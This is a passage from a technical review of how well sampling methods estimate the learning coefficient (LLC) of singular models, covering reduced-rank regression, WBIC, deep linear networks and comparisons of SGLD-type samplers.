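| 3 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.4% | 11.44 | 15% |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 2.1% | 12.54 | 16% |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 1.6% | 13.40 | 16% |
| 6 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 2.8% | 14.11 | 17% |

At widths 1 and 2, the model can't represent the true product. The coefficient is then half the dimension of the set of matrices the model can represent, which is 5.5 at width 1 and 10 at width 2. The slope estimates were 5.50 and 9.93.

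The shortfalls at widths 4 to 6 are too large to be due to chance. The slope estimates from single datasets had standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.9, so the averages are uncertain by less than 0.1. Watanabe attributes the differences to terms of lower order than log n, including the log log n term where m = 2. The log log n term can't be the whole explanation, because m is 1 at width 5 and the estimate there was also too low.

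It is less clear which minima these chains sampled. The prior had a standard deviation of 10, but the proposed moves had a standard deviation of only 0.0012. At the acceptance rates Watanabe reports, a chain would drift by about 0.4 in a flat direction over the whole run, so it explored only a small part of the set of minima. The global λ is therefore only a lower bound on the LLC where each chain ran. At width 6, a minimum with an invertible W₁ has an LLC of 18 rather than 17. An average below the global λ is still too low wherever the chains ran.

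The larger errors in the one-temperature column come from the baseline. In the quadratic example, using the true parameter as the baseline with noisy data made the estimate too low by a fraction 1/log n, or 16% at 500 data points. The same fractional error at width 3 would give an estimate of 11.33, and Watanabe's figures give 11.44.

His figures also give a rough estimate of the results with the trained parameter as the baseline. At width 6 the model can represent any 6 × 6 matrix, so the best fit has 36 free coefficients and its total loss is on average 18 below that of the true parameter. Using this lower loss as the baseline raises the estimate from 14.11 to 17.0, which matches the true coefficient. At width 3 the corresponding correction is 13.5 and the estimate becomes 13.6, less than 1% too high. This supports using the trained parameter when the labels are noisy.

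Imai repeated the exercise with his variance estimator and Watanabe's sampling code, averaging over 100 simulated datasets. He covered all 15 combinations of hidden width H and true rank r with 1 ≤ r ≤ H ≤ 5. He doesn't state the matrix size, but the true coefficients he lists are those of 6 × 6 matrices. The sample size is uncertain because he gives 10,000 in the text and 2,000 in his table's caption.

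Twelve of the 15 averages were too low, one was exact, and two were 0.1% too high. The error depended mostly on whether the model had spare width:

| Type of model | Number of models | Range of relative errors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = r | 5 | −0.1% to 0.9% | 0.1% |
| H > r, m = 1 | 4 | 0.8% to 1.5% | 1.2% |
| H > r, m = 2 | 6 | 1.1% to 2.3% | 1.7% |

The estimator was almost exact for models with no spare width, whose minima are quadratic in every direction that isn't flat. Spare width lowered the estimate even when m was 1, as in Watanabe's test. The estimates were in the right order for every pair of models with different true coefficients, but averaging over 100 datasets makes that much easier, and someone studying a trained network usually has only one.

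Liu and Suzuki report one estimate from the slope method, for three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a true rank of 3. It was 6.329 against a true value of 6, or 5.5% too high. This is weak evidence of an upward bias, because estimates vary between datasets. In Watanabe's experiment, their standard deviation was about 3.5% of λ at the widths with no spare rank.

### Choosing the rank

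Drton and Plummer wanted to choose the model's number of hidden units from data. Their method, the singular BIC, requires the true learning coefficients, but these depend on the true rank, which the statistician is trying to find. They therefore average the penalties for all the possible true ranks, solving for the weights and the scores together.

The simulation used 200 datasets at each sample size, with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a coefficient matrix C of rank 5. The five nonzero singular values of C ranged from 1.2 down to 0.4. With 300 data points, the singular BIC selected the correct rank in the vast majority of runs, while the ordinary BIC nearly always selected rank 3 or 4.

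The coefficients explain most of this difference. Including the weakest component of C improves the total log-likelihood by about ½ × 300 × 0.4² = 24. Going from rank 4 to rank 5 increases the ordinary BIC penalty by half the increase in dimension times log n, which is 8 log n, or about 46. If the true rank were 4, the learning coefficient of the rank-5 model would be only 3 higher than that of the rank-4 model, so a penalty based on the learning coefficient would increase by 3 log n, or about 17. The improvement of 24 exceeds the second increase but not the first.

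Drton and Plummer also ran WBIC with a Metropolis sampler adapted from Watanabe's code, and the ranks it chose varied more. They suggest a better prior would help. The sampler may also have been part of the problem, since they kept only 10,000 steps after a burn-in of 1,000, and the average acceptance rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. They don't report estimates of λ, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those estimates were too high or too low.

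### Overestimating the evidence and underestimating λ

The reduced-rank estimates were mostly too low. This is consistent with the literature, which often describes WBIC as overestimating the log marginal likelihood, because the learning coefficient enters that quantity with a negative sign. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) found this tendency in numerical experiments, and Imai set out to explain it in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*.

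The log marginal likelihood is the negative of the free energy, so its leading terms are −nL_n(w₀) − λ log n. Imai defines WBIC with the same sign, as the average of −nL_n(w), and shows that its expected value exceeds the sum of those two terms by a positive quantity ν, the singular fluctuation. This excess makes the subtracted penalty too small, so an estimate of λ that uses the true parameter as its baseline is too low by ν/log n on average.

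To calculate ν, take the variance of each data point's log-likelihood over the tempered posterior, sum these variances, multiply by β/2 and take the large-sample average. In a non-degenerate model, ν and λ both equal d/2, so the relative error is again 1/log n. Watanabe's one-temperature figures imply that ν was also close to λ in the models with spare width, so the same rule of thumb worked there.

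Imai tested the correction on linear regression and on the two-component normal mixture, but not on reduced-rank regression. For one regression model with 42 data points, the exact log marginal likelihood was −310.13. WBIC gave −308.09, and subtracting the estimated ν brought it to −310.10. On the mixture with 200 data points, the correction removed a little over half of the gap between WBIC and the log marginal likelihood. It can't be expected to remove the whole gap, because the log marginal likelihood contains other bounded terms unrelated to λ.

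Imai's variance method uses no baseline, so its overestimates of λ for the mixture need a different explanation. A likely reason is that the mixture, like the 4 × 4 regression, has minima with different coefficients. It reproduces a single normal distribution when both components are centred at zero, where the LLC is ¾, and also when one component has zero weight and the other is centred at zero. In the second case, if the unused component's mean is not zero, the loss is quadratic in two directions and the LLC is 1.

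Imai's sampler was not confined to one kind of minimum, so at small sample sizes it would have spent part of its time near the less degenerate kind, which raises the average. The relative weight of the more degenerate minima grows only as (nβ)^(1/4), which is consistent with the error falling slowly as the sample size increases. In the 4 × 4 example, the same kind of mixing made the estimate too low because the reference value was for the less degenerate minimum.

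Watanabe's results also cast doubt on the large overestimates that Imai got from the reweighting shortcut. Watanabe used the same shortcut on reduced-rank regression and was never more than 3% off. At Imai's closest temperatures, the weights typically vary by only about 9%, so the shortcut should nearly reproduce the variance estimate, but its estimate was almost twice as high. Having too few low-loss draws can't explain a gap that large, so an implementation error seems more likely.

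## Deep linear networks at random minima, up to 100 million parameters

Reduced-rank regression multiplies two matrices, while a deep linear network (DLN) can multiply any number of them. A DLN can therefore be as deep and as large as a modern neural network, and its global learning coefficient can still be calculated by arithmetic from a formula that Aoyagi published in 2024. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) used this formula to test the SGLD estimator on DLNs with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues included the test in their AISTATS 2025 paper.

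Before this test, there was little evidence that the estimator was accurate on large models. According to Furman and Lau, earlier work had recovered the true coefficient only in models with two parameters. For networks of about two million parameters, it had shown only that estimates varied little between runs, which does not mean they were correct.

### The formula for any number of layers

Take a network with N weight matrices and layer widths H_0, H_1, …, H_N, where H_0 is the number of inputs and H_N the number of outputs. Let r be the rank of the true product, and let Δ_j = H_j − r be the spare width of layer j. The formula depends on a set Σ of the narrowest layers. Σ has ℓ + 1 members, and it satisfies these conditions:

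- Every spare width in Σ is smaller than every spare width outside it.
- The sum S of the spare widths in Σ is at least ℓ times the largest of them.
- S is less than ℓ times the smallest spare width outside Σ.

Let a be the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, or ℓ itself if the division is exact, and let Q be the sum of the squared spare widths in Σ. Then

λ = ½r(H_0 + H_N − r) + ¼[S²/ℓ − Q + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ]

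m = a(ℓ − a) + 1

The first term is half the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices, as in reduced-rank regression. With two layers and all three widths in Σ, ℓ is 2, and a = 1 when S is odd. The last term in the brackets then adds 1/8 to λ, and m becomes 2, as in the two-layer formula.

The condition on the layers outside Σ compares S with the spare widths of those layers, both in Aoyagi's 2025 restatement of the theorem and in Lau and colleagues' version, which leaves the symbol a undefined. Comparing S with the widths inside Σ would contradict the preceding condition.

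A different derivation confirms this reading. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, sort the widths from narrowest to widest and add layers as long as the sum is at least ℓ times the latest width. The first layer that fails this check is one for which S is less than ℓ times its spare width.

Two details in their paper could mislead someone who programs the formula. The expression for the multiplicity lacks the final + 1, so it gives zero whenever ℓ divides S, although a multiplicity is always at least 1. The paper also uses the full widths to define the set of narrow layers for products of any rank, when it should use the spare widths. For example, with widths 3, 3 and 6, with the 6 at one end, and a product of rank 2, the full widths give λ = 7, while the spare widths of 1, 1 and 4 give the correct value of 7.5.

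### Width 6 and rank 2

Suppose every layer has width 6 and the product has rank 2, so every spare width is 4. All layers belong to Σ, and ℓ equals N, the number of matrices. The first term is ½ × 2 × 10 = 10.

With two matrices, S = 12 and Q = 48. Since 12 is divisible by 2, the last term is zero and λ = 10 + ¼(72 − 48) = 16. With three matrices, S = 16, Q = 64 and a = 1, so λ = 10 + ¼(256/3 − 64 + 2/3) = 15.5. The third matrix adds 36 parameters, which raises d/2 from 36 to 54, but λ falls from 16 to 15.5.

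| Matrices | d/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 54 | 15.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 72 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 90 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 180 | 15 | 25 |

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the global learning coefficient of a deep linear network is half the number of independent conditions that define the largest part of its set of minima.

Their result also explains the table. The spare part of the product has to be zero. Picture four spare channels that run through the network, each of which has to break at one of the matrices. If e_j channels break at matrix j, the number of conditions for k channels is

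½(k² + e_1² + e_2² + … + e_N²)

The number of conditions is smallest when the breaks are spread as evenly as possible. With two matrices, each has two breaks, for a total of 12 conditions. With three, the breaks are split 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 11. With four, each has one break, for a total of 10. There are only four breaks, so a fifth matrix would have none, and the coefficient stays at 15 however many more matrices are added.

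Extra width can also have no effect on λ. Inserting a hidden layer of 20 units into the two-matrix network raises d/2 from 36 to 138, but λ stays at 16 because the layer's spare width, 18, is far too large for the layer to be in Σ.

The multiplicity m keeps growing with depth. With a million data points and m = 25, the earlier approximation, (m − 1)/log(nβ), implies that it would lower an estimate by about 2 out of 15. The effect matters only in narrow, deep networks. The largest networks in the test have up to 40 matrices, so m is at most 401 and the shortfall is at most about 36, while their coefficients are in the tens of thousands or higher.

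Furman and Lau also computed λ for many random DLNs with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that it falls with depth. Part of that fall comes from how they sampled the networks. They chose each width at random between 100 and 2,000, then drew the rank between zero and the narrowest width. A deeper network is more likely to include a narrow layer, so it tends to get a lower rank.

### How the test was built

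Furman and Lau built each test network by drawing the number of matrices at random, then every layer width, including those of the input and output. They filled each matrix with standard normal entries, then with probability one half reduced it to a random rank between zero and its maximum possible rank. The resulting parameters are w*, the minimum at which they estimated the LLC.

Each input coordinate was drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, and the output was set to exactly what the network computes at w*. The labels contain no noise, so w* is a global minimum with zero loss on the sample.

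They grouped the networks into six size classes and chose one set of SGLD settings for each class:

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Matrices | Widths | Step size | Steps | Data points | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10K | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
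| 1M | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

Every run used batches of 500 examples and γ = 1. The first 90% of each chain was burn-in, so the estimate is an average over the last 1,000 or 5,000 steps. From the smallest class to the largest, the number of steps rises only fivefold, while the step size falls by a factor of 25 because larger networks need smaller steps to remain stable.

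The published description of the weights can't be complete. With the step size and number of data points used in the 1M class, a chain becomes unstable if the curvature exceeds about 1,100. The smallest network in that class has five 100 × 100 matrices. With standard normal entries and no reduced ranks, the product of the last four has a mean squared singular value of about 10⁸, and the inputs multiply this by 33. Even if the code averages the squared error over the 100 outputs, the steepest curvature is tens of thousands of times the limit, and wider networks exceed it by more.

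These chains would have overflowed almost at once, so the code must have scaled down either the weights or the loss. Either change leaves the true coefficient the same but alters the curvatures, which determine how large the sampler's errors are. Anyone repeating the experiment from the papers alone has to guess this scale.

### What the plots show

The main result is a log-log plot of estimates against Aoyagi's values, in which the points follow the diagonal across all six size classes. Furman and Lau conclude that the estimator can "accurately recover the theoretically predicted learning coefficient" up to at least 100 million parameters.

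A logarithmic plot is a lenient test of accuracy. If an axis is 10 centimetres long and covers five powers of ten, an estimate that is 20% too high sits only 1.6 millimetres above the diagonal. Much of the apparent agreement also comes from the range of network sizes. When all the widths equal H, ½H² is less than twice the true λ, whatever the depth and rank. Using ½H² as the estimate, without any sampling, would therefore put every point within 6 millimetres of the diagonal.

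Even with that comparison, the result is not trivial, because the test networks have unequal widths and the estimator receives only losses and gradients, not a formula. An estimate based only on the parameter count, d/2, can be ten or more times larger than λ in deep networks. The plot rules out errors of that size, but it shows much less about errors of 10 or 20 per cent, which matter when a researcher compares two similar networks.

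Two other plots in the papers are better suited to this. One shows each size class separately on linear axes, and the other shows the distribution of the relative error in each class. Furman and Lau don't give a mean, standard deviation or order preservation rate for any class, so the test doesn't provide an error bar for a new estimate.

Lau and colleagues repeated the test at minima found by training. They ran SGD, which trains on random batches, for 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, then estimated the LLC at the final parameters. They report that the estimates remained accurate, and take this as reassurance about using the same training data both to find the minimum and to estimate its LLC.

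The noiseless labels weaken that reassurance, because overfitting requires noise to fit. The sample has far more points than the network has inputs, so any parameters with zero training loss compute the true product exactly. The repeat is still a useful check because SGD stops near a minimum, not exactly at one, and the estimator evidently tolerates this.

The trained minimum may also have a different LLC from w*, because training can reach the same product with matrices whose ranks differ from those at w*, and these ranks affect the LLC. The experiment still compares both estimates with the same reference value.

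### When the global coefficient is the right reference

Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the minima, but the test applies it to minima drawn at random. Furman and Lau expect the LLC at these minima to be close to the formula's value, but they "do not know that for certain".

The two values are equal at every minimum if the rank r of the product equals the narrowest width. A small change to the parameters cannot lower the rank, and the rank can never exceed the narrowest width, so the product keeps rank r near w*. The matrices of rank r form a set with r(H_0 + H_N − r) dimensions, and small changes to the weights can move the product in every direction along that set. The loss is quadratic in exactly that many directions and flat in the rest.

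The LLC is then ½r(H_0 + H_N − r) everywhere. Aoyagi gives the same global value for this case, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that the set of minima is smooth.

If the rank is lower than the narrowest width, the LLC can exceed the global value, as it did in the 4 × 4 example, where it was 8 instead of 7.5. The gap can be wider with more layers. Take three 6 × 6 matrices whose product has rank 2, for which λ = 15.5:

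| Ranks of the three matrices | LLC | Reference value | Apparent error of a perfect estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has rank 2, two have rank 6 | 18 | 15.5 | 16% too high |
| Two have rank 2, one has rank 6 | 16 | 15.5 | 3% too high |
| All have rank 2 | 15.5 | 15.5 | none |

The first two rows follow from the change of coordinates used in the 4 × 4 example, which absorbs an invertible matrix into its neighbour. Absorbing two invertible matrices leaves a single 6 × 6 matrix, whose 36 quadratic directions give an LLC of 18. Absorbing one leaves a two-matrix network in which both ranks are 2 and the LLC is 16.

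At the first of these minima, an estimate of 15.5 would match the reference while being 14% too low.

When all widths equal H, the gap between the LLC and the global coefficient is largest when a single zero matrix makes the whole product zero. The LLC is then ½H². If the width is much larger than the number of matrices N, the global coefficient is smaller by a factor of about 2N/(N + 1), which is 1.33 for two matrices and 1.9 for twenty.

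How often such gaps arose depends on how the ranks were drawn. The reference is exact for any network with no reduced matrix, and for any other network whose drawn ranks are all at least the narrowest width. If Furman and Lau randomly chose whether to reduce the rank of each matrix separately, about 12% of the networks in the 1K class would have no reduced matrix, and only about 1% in the 100M class. If they made one random choice for the whole network, half of the networks in every class would have no reduced matrix.

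If the choice to reduce a matrix is made separately for each one, about a third of the networks in the 1K class would have exactly one reduced matrix, which is the case with the largest gap in the width-6 example. In the 100M class, about 4% would. Most deep networks would have many reduced matrices, and the example suggests that the gap shrinks quickly as their number grows. The values are therefore more likely to be close for deep networks than for shallow ones.

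This doesn't establish how large the effect was in the published plots, because that depends on each network's ranks. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided the problem in a later test on small DLNs by recording those ranks and computing a reference value for each minimum. SGLD was accurate there at minima drawn at random, but its estimates were too low at the most degenerate ones.

### The chains that are missing

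Some SGLD chains overflowed and returned no estimate. If each class began with 100 runs, then 1, 0, 0, 1, 7 and 46 are missing from the six classes in order of size. Lau and colleagues mention both overflow and limited computing resources but don't give separate counts, so most of the 46 missing runs may never have been started.

The chains that overflowed are unlikely to be a random sample. Dropping them removes the networks on which the chosen step size worked worst, so the accuracy of the remaining estimates applies only to chains that did not overflow. A user who sees an overflow at least knows that something went wrong, but problems are harder to notice in chains that came close to overflowing and still returned a number.

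Lau and colleagues looked for these using the Metropolis acceptance probability, which they recommend keeping between 0.9 and 0.95. Because they tuned the settings once for each size class, not for each network, the average acceptance probability varied widely, with a tail of low values. They warn that the estimates in this tail may be poor. In the 100M class, they used one step size for networks with 2 to 40 matrices, which can have very different curvatures despite similar parameter counts.

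In this diagnostic, a low acceptance probability means that the numerical error is large, so the step size has to be reduced. Both papers mistakenly give the opposite advice, to increase the step size when the probability is below the range and decrease it when the probability is above.

The printed acceptance formula also needs ε replaced with ε/2 to match the SGLD update in the same papers. The formula is for steps that add ε times the gradient of the log density and noise of variance 2ε, but the SGLD update adds ε/2 times the gradient and noise of variance ε.

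Known true values also informed the choice of settings. Furman and Lau write that comparing with theoretical values gave them "strong feedback" on their procedures, and Lau and colleagues say their recommendations rest largely on experience with DLNs. The test then applies those recommendations to DLNs. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but the result shows only that good settings exist for this family, and is not an independent check of the tuning procedure. A step size can match a known total because its errors cancel, as in the quadratic example with two directions.

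A stronger test would fix the tuning procedure in advance, apply it to each network without using λ, and report every chain, including the failures. Users of the estimator have to tune it without λ when a network's true coefficient is unknown.

### Estimates during training

In another experiment on DLNs, Furman and Lau tracked the estimate through training. The networks had five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width, and learned the diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Starting from very small weights, such a network learns these values one at a time. Its loss stays nearly constant, drops as the network learns another value, and then levels off again.

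At each checkpoint, they replaced the training labels with the network's current outputs. This makes the current parameters a global minimum of the new loss, so the LLC is well defined even during training. They then ran 100 SGLD steps of size 10⁻⁶ with γ = 1 and batches of 128. The estimate rose each time the loss dropped, and they conclude that it detects changes in the network's structure, in this case its rank.

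They don't compare these estimates with true values, but Aoyagi's formula supplies them. A network trained from random weights has a product of full rank 5 at every checkpoint, because the values it has not yet learned are small but not exactly zero. If the hidden layers have at least five units, the rank equals the narrowest width, so the global coefficient is also the LLC:

λ = ½ × 5 × (5 + 5 − 5) = 12.5

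The true LLC therefore never changes during training. For wide networks, the interpretation fails even if we treat the small values as exactly zero. If the hidden layers have more than ten units, they fall outside Σ, and the global coefficient for a product of rank r is ½r(10 − r) + ½(5 − r)², which is 12.5 for every r from 0 to 5.

The rise in the estimate must come from the conditions of the measurement. With 10,000 data points, nβ is about 1,090. By the formula for a quadratic direction, 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶ then bring the loss to 95% of its final level only where the curvature is above about 28. Directions associated with a value the network has not yet learned are much flatter, so they add almost nothing to the estimate. As the value grows, so does the curvature, and the estimate rises.

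The estimate still responds to the singular values of the product, and it rises when the loss drops. But it rises because the short chain underestimates the LLC by different amounts before and after each drop. A sampler that ran long enough to measure every direction accurately would return about 12.5 throughout.

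## Five samplers compared, and how the error changes with size

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared SGLD with four other samplers of the tempered posterior. They ran the samplers on DLNs with up to about 100 million parameters, at minima whose true LLC they could compute. The samplers differ in how they turn a gradient into a step, but all five start at w*, estimate the gradient from random batches and use the same Gaussian prior to stay near w*.

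### How the samplers differ

As before, t stands for nβ, g for the batch gradient of the loss and η for the step size.

SGLD uses the same fixed step size for every parameter throughout a chain. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, so the chain moves slowly in flatter ones.

RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD (RMSPropSGLD) gives each parameter its own step size, using a rule from RMSProp, a method for training networks. It keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient g², updating v to bv + (1 − b)g², with b slightly below 1. It then replaces η in the SGLD step with η/(√v + c), where the small constant c prevents division by zero. Parameters with small gradients therefore get larger step sizes and correspondingly more noise.

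The Adam-like sampler (AdamSGLD) is modelled on Adam, another widely used training method. It scales the steps the same way as RMSPropSGLD, but also replaces the current gradient of the loss with a running average of recent gradients. It still draws new noise at every step.

SGHMC (stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) gives the parameters a momentum p. At each step, the gradient changes the momentum, friction removes a fraction α of it, and the sampler adds noise with variance 2αη. The parameters then move by p. Successive moves tend to point the same way, so the chain spreads faster along a flat direction than SGLD with the same step size η. With α = 0.1, it spreads as fast as SGLD with a step size of 20η.

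SGNHT (the stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) is a version of SGHMC that adjusts its own friction. Batch gradients add noise of unknown size, which makes the momentum too large. SGNHT compares the average squared momentum with its intended value, η, and raises or lowers the friction to correct any difference.

### What the update rules do to an estimate

Adaptive step sizes protect a chain from overflowing. In RMSPropSGLD, v already includes (1 − b)g² when the sampler divides by √v, so |g|/√v can't exceed 1/√(1 − b). For b = 0.99 that limit is 10, so the loss gradient can move a parameter by at most 5ηt in one step. SGLD has no such limit, so its chains can diverge where the loss is very steep.

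The same feature can bias the estimate upward. A sampler whose step size varies with position needs an extra correction term, which the published RMSPropSGLD rule omits. Without it, the chain spends too much time where the loss is steep, because its steps are small there. For the quadratic loss ½hw², if v follows the current gradient exactly, the step size is proportional to 1/|w|, which doubles the average of w² and therefore the estimate. The error is smaller when v is a slow running average. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimated the LLC at minima drawn at random and say they can't explain it. The missing term is one possible explanation.

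AdamSGLD has another source of upward error because its averaged gradient lags behind the chain's position. Let a = th + γ, as in the earlier calculations for a quadratic direction. If the running average gives its previous value a weight of 0.9, the lag makes the estimate 5% too high when the parameter's step size times a is about 0.01. SGLD reaches the same error when this product is 0.19.

The printed rules for the two momentum samplers multiply the gradient by η/2, as SGLD does, but their noise has variance 2αη, which requires a factor of η. As printed, both samplers would eventually sample at half the intended inverse temperature and give estimates of about 2λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland report accurate estimates from both, so either their code differs from the printed rules or short chains offset the doubling at the step sizes they chose.

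SGNHT also adjusts its friction very slowly. If the squared momentum were twice its target and η were 10⁻⁷, the friction would rise by only about 0.005 in 50,000 steps. At that step size, SGNHT should behave almost exactly like SGHMC, and the two gave similar results.

### Results from 100K to 100M parameters

The main comparison used special minima, which are built to be the most degenerate ones, so that the LLC equals the global coefficient in Aoyagi's formula. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 networks for each of four size classes. All the layers of a network had the same width H, and their product had a rank r between zero and H/2. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps with a million data points, batches of 500 and γ = 1, and only the last 10% of the steps counted towards the estimate. They repeated this over a range of step sizes.

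| Class | Matrices | Width | Possible number of parameters | Advantage of RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | 5,000 to 2.5 million | Less clear |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | 20,000 to 20 million | Clear |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 500,000 to 80 million | Clear |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 500,000 to 360 million | Narrower than at 10M |

The four classes overlap a great deal. A network with two 500 × 500 matrices could belong to any of them, so comparing classes means comparing broad mixtures of networks.

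With very small steps, a chain hardly leaves w*, and the relative error is close to 1. Larger steps raise the estimate, eventually above the true value. All five samplers had a mean relative error of zero at some step size, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because any sampler whose average estimate rises smoothly from near zero to above the true value must match it at some step size.

The samplers differed more in how they behaved around that point. A significant fraction of the SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where the mean error was close to zero, returning NaN ("not a number") because of a numerical failure such as an overflow. This happened in all four classes.

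The curvature of the loss helps explain why SGLD does badly with a single step size for networks of different depths. At a minimum where every nonzero singular value of the weight matrices is 1, r² directions have a curvature proportional to the number of matrices N, because a change in any of the matrices can alter the same part of the product. Another 2r(H − r) directions have a curvature that doesn't depend on N, and the rest have none. The singular values in the test networks varied moderately, so this pattern should hold roughly. Networks in the 10M class have between 2 and 20 matrices, so the largest stable step size differs by a factor of about ten within the class. A step size large enough for the shallow networks can make the chains in the deep ones diverge.

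RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate on average over a wider range of step sizes. They probably gained little from separating steep directions from flat ones within a matrix, because the networks' weights include random rotations that mix all the directions together. The entries of one matrix therefore have gradients of similar size and get similar steps. The samplers can still adapt to each network as a whole. For example, if two networks each have ten matrices, one with a rank of 5% of its width and the other 50%, typical gradients are about five times smaller in the lower-rank network, counting only the quadratic directions. RMSPropSGLD therefore takes steps about five times larger in that network. SGLD uses the same step size for both, although the lower-rank network has more flat directions to explore.

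A mean error near zero is useful only if the individual errors are small too. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore plotted the mean error against the standard deviation, leaving out any setting at which 10% or more of the estimates were NaN. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did best on the two measures combined, most clearly at 1M and 10M parameters and by a narrower margin at 100M. They also appeared better at 100K, but less clearly. In a separate test on networks of around 10,000 parameters, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. The best sampler may therefore depend on model size, though Hitchcock and Hoogland say this needs further investigation.

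The range of depths could explain part of this. The number of matrices varies by a factor of 5 in the 100K class and by a factor of 10 at 1M and 10M, so a single SGLD step size should do less harm at 100K. But it varies by a factor of 20 at 100M, so the same reasoning predicts a larger advantage for the adaptive samplers there, not a smaller one.

The baseline loss may also have made the five samplers harder to tell apart at 100K, especially in the smallest networks. According to the published formula, the baseline comes from one batch of 500 examples rather than the whole dataset. If the labels are noisy, that batch's loss varies by chance, and the estimator multiplies the variation by t, or about 72,400. The size of the effect depends on the label noise, which the paper doesn't report. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per output, every sampler's estimates would vary by about a third of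 λ at width 50 but only about 1% at width 500.

Random variation in the chain is negligible at the larger sizes. The excess loss of a single draw has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√λ, which is 0.3% when λ is 100,000. Most of the remaining spread must therefore come from biases that differ between networks, so running more chains with the same settings would not reduce it.

### Putting networks in the right order

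RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD also had high order preservation rates over a wider range of step sizes, especially in the larger classes. Both ranked networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Short chains would produce this result if they underestimated every network's coefficient by a similar fraction.

However, the test networks are easy to order by λ. Aoyagi's formula puts λ between 0.26H² and 0.47H² for every network in these classes, whatever its depth and rank. Sorting the networks by width would put more than 90% of the pairs in the right order without any sampling. A high rate on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a sampler can order networks of equal width, such as checkpoints of one model.

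### Accuracy with and without a known answer

Three claims about these samplers are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a sampler is accurate at one well-chosen step size, which was true of all five on average. The test by Lau and colleagues supports this claim for SGLD, since they chose one set of settings for each size class.

The evidence supports a stronger claim for RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD at special minima, most strongly at 1M and 10M, which is that they are accurate over a range of step sizes, so approximate tuning is good enough. It doesn't support this for SGLD, whose chains began to fail at about the step size where its average became correct.

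Users of the estimator need accurate estimates without knowing the true value, and neither test shows that they can get them. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the estimates at every step size with the true values, but they didn't test how accurate the estimates are when a rule chooses the step size from the chain alone.

Overly large steps are easier to detect with RMSPropSGLD than with AdamSGLD. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jumped to values orders of magnitude above d/2, which no LLC can exceed, and the recorded losses showed large spikes. AdamSGLD got worse gradually, without an obvious sign of trouble. A user of RMSPropSGLD can therefore find the upper end of the workable range of step sizes even when λ is unknown.

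Steps that are too small produce no such warning. A user could look for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant, but this check can also fail. If the chain equilibrates in the steep directions and hardly moves in the very flat ones, the estimate stays constant but includes only the steep directions' contribution. Special minima have this mixture of steep and very flat directions.

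Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a small four-layer language model, estimating a version of the LLC for individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves over training when they changed the step size, and its losses had fewer spikes. When the steps were too large, it returned NaN, whereas SGLD could return plausible numbers. The disagreement between SGLD's curves is good evidence that SGLD was wrong at some step sizes, because conflicting estimates can't all be right. The consistency of RMSPropSGLD's curves is weaker evidence that its estimates were right, because estimates can agree and still be wrong.

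*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the LLC of one trained model repeatedly, changing only γ and the SGLD step size, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult and that anyone comparing two estimates must keep these settings constant.

In a quadratic direction, the estimate stops depending on γ once γ is much smaller than th. A dependence that continues over orders of magnitude of γ suggests that the prior influenced the result more than the loss did at many of these settings. Keeping the settings constant makes such estimates comparable in a limited sense, but doesn't make them accurate.

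### Does the bias grow with the number of parameters?

Adding parameters doesn't by itself change the relative error. Two independent copies of a network, treated as a single model, have twice as many parameters. The true coefficient also doubles, as does the estimate on average, so the relative error stays the same. If the relative error grows in larger networks, something else must be changing with size, such as the mix of curvatures, the degeneracy of the minimum or the sampler's settings.

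Degeneracy can also change while the number of parameters stays fixed. In the two-parameter polynomial networks that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues studied, the exact coefficient can fall as layers are added. They propose using these exact values to calibrate samplers, but their algorithm handles only two parameters, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of degeneracy.

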